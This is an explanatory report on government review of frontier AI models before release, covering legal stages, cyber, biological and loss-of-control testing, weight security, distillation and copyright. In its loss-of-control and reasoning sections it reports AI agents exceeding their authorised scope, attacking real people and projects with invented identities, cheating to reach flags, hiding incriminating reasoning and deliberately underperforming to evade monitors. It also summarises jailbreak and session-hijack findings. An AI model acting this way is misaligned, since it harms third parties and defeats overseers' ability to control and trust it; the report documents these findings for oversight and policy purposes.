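# Government review of frontier AI models before release: what it can check, and voluntary frameworks compared with licensing

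## Where a government can step in before a model is released

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, several governments have begun examining these models before public release, because a model that helps a programmer find a bug or a chemist plan a synthesis may also help someone break into a power company's network or make a weapon. In some countries developers give officials access by agreement, in others they must file reports, and in a few a service needs government approval before it launches.

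A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A developer that wants to keep control therefore leaves the weights on its own servers and sells access. Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, and it usually happens in stages. Before release, testers carry out a pre-deployment evaluation to measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Elicitation is the effort testers make, with tools, prompts and repeated attempts, to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do much of this testing, and both rely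 on the developers' consent.

### How the question arose

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences for AI. Altman agreed. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he proposed either a US agency or a global one. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the one for new medicines, and for an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Christina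 Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though under questioning she allowed that some tools might need a licence. The law firm Pillsbury listed senators from both parties among the supporters of a federal agency, but Congress has not created one.

President Biden acted without Congress when he issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs, the protection of their weights and the results of their safety tests, but it did not make them ask permission for anything. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the models concerned by three dangers: helping non-experts with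 weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery of software flaws, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another order that month, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). Cooperation continued under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had each made to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after public release.

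Less than fifteen months after the repeal, Anthropic reported a model that closely fitted the second of Biden's three dangers. According to its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview could autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public and gave it to a limited set of organisations for defensive work. This decision was voluntary, and a footnote in the card states that even Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it.

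Not everyone was convinced that the caution was necessary. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, likened the announcement to OpenAI's in 2019, when it withheld its text generator GPT-2 over fears of disinformation and spam that now seem exaggerated. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, judged the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. In either case, a private company had decided who could use a powerful hacking tool and when. Two months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of such models.

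### One model, stage by stage

While a model is in training, it exists only on the developer's machines, and almost everything can still be undone because the company can stop the run, change the data or delete the weights. A government can ask to be told that the run is taking place, who holds the weights and how well the company guards them. Theft of the weights can't be undone, which explains why Biden's order included questions about physical and digital security.

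The same order also shows how early a government can make demands, since it applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a qualifying model. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold.

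An official can learn from such counts how big a model is, but little about what it will be able to do. Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very strong in general, but it reports the leap in hacking ability from testing. In *Project Glasswing*, the company attributes that ability to the model's broader skill with software. A report filed at the start of training probably could not have included this leap.

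The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model for real work before any outsider has access. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company held a 24-hour review beforehand, for the first time, because it was concerned that the model might damage its internal systems. A government could ask for notice of internal deployment, reports of anything that goes wrong, and a copy of the model to test. The choice of copy matters because a reviewer who gets only the finished product may think the model can't do a task when it is only refusing to. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards for some of its evaluations.

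The developer can switch off an internal model at any time but cannot undo what the model has already done. Anthropic describes a few troubling actions by early internal versions and acknowledges that it found some problems in its safety processes only after internal use had begun.

Six weeks passed between that first internal use and the April announcement. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. The two periods are not quite equivalent, but they suggest that a government may have little time if it waits for internal deployment before asking for access.

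With Mythos Preview the first outsiders were evaluators, government organisations among them, who tested for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Then came the selected partners. Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity. At this point a government can ask for test results, for early access for its own defenders, or for a say in who else is on the list. (The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 falls just before this stage.)

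The developer knows every partner by name and can close an account at once, but the partner still has what it learned, including knowledge of unrepaired flaws. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The number of partners also tends to grow. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

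Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it did release Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Fable 5 as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos with more guardrails and filters. Once a model is on general access, a government can still ask for test results or order a withdrawal, as the US government in effect did in June 2026, but by then the model has paying customers.

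Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut off both models for every customer. The government feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Fable 5 became available again at the end of June.

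A government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but this cuts off harmless users along with dangerous ones. Withdrawal also doesn't recall what the model has already produced. Code it wrote for a customer remains on the customer's computer, and a rival may have collected its answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

Some developers go one stage further and publish the weights for anyone to download. The Mythos example doesn't reach this stage, because Anthropic has offered those models only through its own service and those of large cloud companies. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Websites can delete the file, which slows new downloads, but every existing copy keeps working, and its owner can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A government therefore has to ask for any checks or changes before the developer publishes the weights. Afterwards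 it can only prepare for the consequences, for instance by getting vulnerable software repaired.

### Six degrees of state involvement

The law determines what a government may do at any of these stages, from playing no special role to imposing an outright ban.

| Degree | What the state can do | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No special role | Apply ordinary law if a model causes harm | A novel, which no official reads before it goes on sale |
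| Access by agreement | Examine a model if the developer consents, and give advice | A householder who invites the fire brigade to look round |
| Binding duties to report, assess or audit | Demand information or an independent check, while the developer decides when to release | A company that must file audited accounts but chooses its own products |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Insist on tests, and stop or restrict a particular model if the risk is unacceptable | A restaurant that an inspector can close after a bad visit |
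| Licensing | Keep a model off the market, or a developer out of business, until the state grants permission | A driving licence |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Forbid a whole class of models to everyone until some general condition holds | A beach that the council closes until the water is clean |

A power to block and a licensing requirement both let the state keep a model from the public. If the authority does nothing, though, a developer can release its model under a power to block but not under a licensing requirement. Graham wanted a licence that could put a company out of business, so his applied to the developer, while the review of new medicines that Marcus had in mind applies to each product. Under a prohibition, developers cannot apply for permission, so they all wait equally long, however careful they are.

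One country can step in at several of these points at once. In *United States*, an overview of the American rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam finds that the federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements while states impose duties. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would require evaluation before deployment and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) expect that the way California puts its law into practice will affect AI governance well beyond the United States.

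### Legal force and timing

Government involvement can be voluntary or binding, depending on whether the developer may legally refuse it, and it can come before or after release. People often confuse these two distinctions, so a review before release sounds like an approval, and a binding rule sounds like a barrier to release.

Government measures can be voluntary or binding and can apply before or after release, and all four combinations exist. Anthropic voluntarily let government testers try Mythos Preview before its partners had it. The voluntary agreements with NIST also cover the period after release. Biden's reporting rules were binding and could apply before training started, but they gave officials no power to hold a model back. California's mandatory incident reports come after something has gone wrong. The June 2026 directive was also binding, and it took away a product that customers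 were already using. It interfered with a developer's business more than any of the other measures, and it did not come from any system of pre-release review.

A company can also be under pressure to take steps that are legally voluntary. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When the company announced the model's return, it promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. No statute compels it to keep that promise, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the government had just taken its best product off the market for more than two weeks.

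## What reviewers can test: cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers

The usefulness of Anthropic's promise to hand over its models before release depends on how much government testers can learn from them. The fullest public record of such testing comes from UK AISI, which had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. In 2023, its testers mostly asked chatbots questions. In 2026, they were leaving a model alone in a simulated company network for a day or two to see whether it could take control.

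### From access to a verdict

Testers can begin with the version of a model that customers use, including its filters, to see whether the safeguards hold. To measure the model's abilities, they need a version with the safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's status as a trusted partner lets it disable the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests.

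Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester who can read it learns more than from the result alone. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, often asked AISI's test system for permission before an attack and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. But this written reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's safety report for the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes Astra as less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information into its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in a test without being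 detected.

With the weights, a tester could also retrain the model or study its internal workings. Developers of closed models have good reason not to send their weights anywhere, because they could be stolen, but open-weight models don't pose this problem. In the summer of 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Documents can cover what tests can't, such as how a company has used a model internally. OpenAI's card discloses that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards.

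AISI keeps 95 narrow hacking problems at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Each problem also has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

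The score depends heavily on how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) the testers allow, so a test with a low limit can miss much of what a model can do. AISI stops each model at 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-term comparisons, and it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. It set the limit at 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and it expects that performance would have kept rising beyond that.

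Evaluators score a cyber test by whether the model retrieves a flag, a piece of data hidden in the target system. But a model can reach the flag by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts to check whether a success was genuine. A single run can produce tens of millions of tokens, so AISI has built software to help with the reading.

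Deciding how dangerous a model is from its test scores requires more judgement than any other step. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No test score corresponds exactly to that definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system, and concludes from the investigation as a whole that Astra meets the threshold. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark for its own threshold. AISI reports what a model did under stated conditions without setting a public pass mark, and the developer or the government decides how to respond.

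### Hacking, one task at a time

No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, scoring 71.4% on expert tasks to Mythos Preview's 68.6% in a comparison reported by Digital Watch. Both scored well above GPT-5.4, at 52.4%. AISI's two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so these results don't show which of the two models is better.

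AISI also converts such results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed four times out of five on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

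It's hard to know by how much, because the suite was too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. These results show that the models are very capable, but not how far their abilities exceed what the suite can measure.

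### Hacking a whole network

A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

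In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 (AISI had first reported 2). The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had never finished it. A developer can therefore change what a model can do without changing its name, which makes review harder.

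The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, gives results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders deliberately planted no route to the target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped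 review the design. The work took five months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

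| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after a break-in than of whether it can break in. But AISI thinks larger budgets, better tools or a human steering the model could have improved the results.

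Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expects open-weight models with comparable skills to appear during 2027.

### Biology: measuring help to a novice

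Testers can have a model attack a simulated network. A language model can't do physical laboratory work, so for biological risks testers usually assess whether it would help a person do something dangerous that the person could not have done alone.

Written questions are the cheapest test. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, by the end of 2025 frontier models had far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. Because the questions measure a model's knowledge but not whether a beginner could use it, AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and help troubleshoot experiments.

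To test how much a model helps novices, reviewers compare beginners who use the model with beginners who have only the internet. The difference in their results is called uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. That ratio alone does not show how many people succeeded, since it could describe a rise from 1 person in 100 to about 5, or from 15 to about 75. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that models were helping non-experts succeed at lab work previously out of their reach.

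A randomised trial that appeared in February 2026 assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series of tasks, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. This doesn't contradict AISI's figure for protocols, because a beginner may get a good plan from a model and still contaminate the samples.

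The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle what the far stronger models of late 2026 would add. Laboratory trials come closest to the danger that worries governments, but participants need time to learn and do the work, so several new models may come out before the results do. Reviewers of a model that is about to be released will mostly have to rely on written tests and infer the rest.

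### Loss of control: what a model does unasked

Reviewers test for loss of control by looking for behaviour nobody requested, such as deceiving people, exceeding the limits of a task or sabotaging the work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models it had tested had spontaneously behaved harmfully.

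This changed in July 2026, during one of AISI's own evaluations. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models working as agents, which used software tools and chose their own steps. In 10 of the runs, agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigation has found no evidence of real-world harm.

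AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is a poor guide to how often it would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The test was partly to blame. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the systems inside and outside the exercise but did not explain how agents could use the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI has since promised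 tighter network controls and live monitoring.

AISI then deliberately tested for the same behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of Astra before its public release, in which other language models simulated the entire environment so that nothing Astra did could reach a real system. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain (the outside code on which other programs depend) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

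OpenAI had assessed the same model more favourably. Its system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be true, since a model has far more reason to attack someone in a difficult hacking exercise than in everyday programming. But a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have expected Astra to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, and it did much worse. This is probably the best published argument for having an outsider design some of the tests.

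### Safeguards: how long they hold

Safeguard testing uses the product as customers will receive it. Testers act as attackers, trying to make the model act against its own user or help with something it should refuse.

CAISI did the latter with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for a user. Its testers combined conventional software flaws with weaknesses specific to AI, and found that an attacker could take over a user's session and impersonate that user on other sites. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it.

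AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was slower and more repetitive. It began in May 2025 and covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied special configurations for probing particular weaknesses, and the two sides met roughly once a week during testing. AISI also collaborates voluntarily with Anthropic on model security. Such arrangements give a government no power to block a release, but they do give it some influence over the product beforehand if the company wants to fix what the testers find.

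A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. AISI has found some form of bypass in every system it has tested, so it measures how long the search takes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Two months after publishing that figure, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The search time reflects the effort an attacker needed when the test was run, and a new method can reduce it.

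For open-weight models, testers also have to check whether safeguards still work after someone else retrains the model. In October 2026, AISI examined open-weight models for protein research whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training.

### What only a state can check

Private testers can do much of this work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the security company tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than the earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the top level. Another firm, Gray Swan, tested Astra's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material. After its July incident, AISI itself asked METR, a non-profit that measures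 AI capabilities, for an independent review. Like government reviewers, private testers need the developer's consent to test a closed model without its filters. Universities and companies can also run trials with novices, since they have laboratories and can recruit volunteers.

A government has a clear advantage where the correct answers are secret. A tester can't judge a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon without knowing how to build one, and the people who know work under security clearance. Intelligence agencies also have some idea of what hostile states can already do by hacking, and without that knowledge it's difficult to estimate how much a model would add. A company without clearance also can't apply the classified American threshold for covered frontier models.

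Governments can also compare a result with what they know about their own country's defences. Haigh based his warning about Zero Energy on the security practices that the NCSC often sees in British organisations. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses its findings in its regular work with AI companies and national security partners.

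## What reviewers can check on intellectual property

Officials reviewing a model's intellectual property could check whether the developer can protect its model from theft, or whether it had the right to use the books, articles and images in the training data. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), addresses theft. It sets a national policy to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries" and doesn't mention copyright. European and Chinese rules also cover the training data.

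### Guarding the weights

Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect a stolen copy of the weights. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but a thief can remove it by retraining the model. Theft is also far cheaper than development. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A reviewer who finds a dangerous ability behind good safeguards therefore also needs to know how well the company guards its weights.

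RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and graded defences by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. Defences at the lowest grade, security level 1 (SL1), stop only amateurs.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive access |
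| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff who can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production use; eight layers |

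In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. A first version of a detailed standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), appeared in May 2026, but that doesn't mean any company meets it.

Developers' public statements on security mostly describe goals. Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes security goals, which the company describes as public but "not hard commitments". Google DeepMind's framework has recommended levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. An outside estimate in the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3. If that is right, their model weights are vulnerable to theft by the foreign states that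 most worry the US government.

The same essay describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The episode suggests that choosing partners carefully doesn't help much if someone else can get into their accounts, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights.

Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' security claims are accurate. A government reviewer could learn more by counting the copies of the weights, reading the access logs and hiring a team to try to break in. RAND's scale calls for testing by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code from SL3 upwards. At SL4, the testers also try to extract the weights.

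Some of these defences are easy to measure. If the weights take up a terabyte and the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy them through that connection. But RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work without hurting legitimate use, and about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, so an inspector would have a fairly clear standard for ordinary security, though the standard for defence against states is still disputed.

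### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model through false accounts and against the competitor's terms of service.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo made that accusation in April. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gave much larger numbers.

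| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company's activity was most intense. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high if Moonshot's activity lasted the full three months. Anthropic made the attributions from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

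Three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made similar accusations in September. They named six companies, including all those in the table except Xiaomi. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing directed them. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Borrowing does go in both directions. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American developers whose products build on Chinese open models. But the Chinese developers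 chose to publish those models, so this is a weak parallel to collecting answers through fake accounts.

It isn't clear that distillation is legally theft. A Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a company can't simply claim copyright in its model's answers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", but didn't say where that line is. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, data and model design.

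Before release, a reviewer could check whether a service hides the model's detailed reasoning, spots coordinated accounts and verifies suspicious customers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. If so, such defences can protect one model but send the distiller to a less protected one.

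A reviewer should also check how the defences affect honest customers. The three agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Secrets in government hands

A government that examines a model to protect it may also create another place from which it can be stolen. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and disloyal insiders, and on "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure". It doesn't specify a security level for the government's own systems. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. One such law, the Trade Secrets Act, already makes it a crime for federal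 employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a prosecution would not make the leaked information secret again.

The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It says participating companies may also face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks. Those results need protection too, because a record of a successful attack may describe an unrepaired software flaw.

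The simplest precaution is to leave the weights with the developer and let reviewers connect to its servers to run their tests, which avoids creating another copy to guard. But this does little to protect design knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods that improve a model. A reviewer checking the developer's security will need many such conversations.

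Government involvement can also improve a company's defences. Three days after the order, President Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry on data centre security. The Congressional Research Service suggests this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support, roughly the help RAND thought SL5 would require.

### Other people's work in the training data

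A reviewer checking whether a developer respected other people's intellectual property would need to start with the developer's records. Good records list each dataset's source, the date it was obtained and its licence. The reviewer could compare the files with those in known pirate libraries, or pick items at random and ask for proof of purchase or permission. Without records, the reviewer can learn little, because asking a model what it was trained on doesn't produce reliable answers.

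The records could also show whether the developer respected opt-outs. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. An inspector can compare a crawler's log with the site's robots.txt file from the same day. This won't catch everything. If a newspaper blocks crawlers but someone has pasted its article into a forum, a developer may collect it from there.

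Testers can also examine the model itself by giving it the opening of a passage and measuring how much of the rest it produces. The result depends on the book and the method. In a lawsuit by 13 authors against Meta, experts could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of its Llama models, even with prompts designed to extract them. In 2025, a team led by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper calculated word probabilities directly from the weights of one Llama model. The model was more likely than not to reproduce a 50-token excerpt exactly for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. A filter on the finished product can hide memorised text, so testers have to examine an open-weight model without one.

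### European summaries and Chinese samples

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to have a copyright policy. European law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining of their work, and the policy must cover how the developer finds and respects these opt-outs. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, using an official template to list the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. These requirements also apply to free open-weight models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

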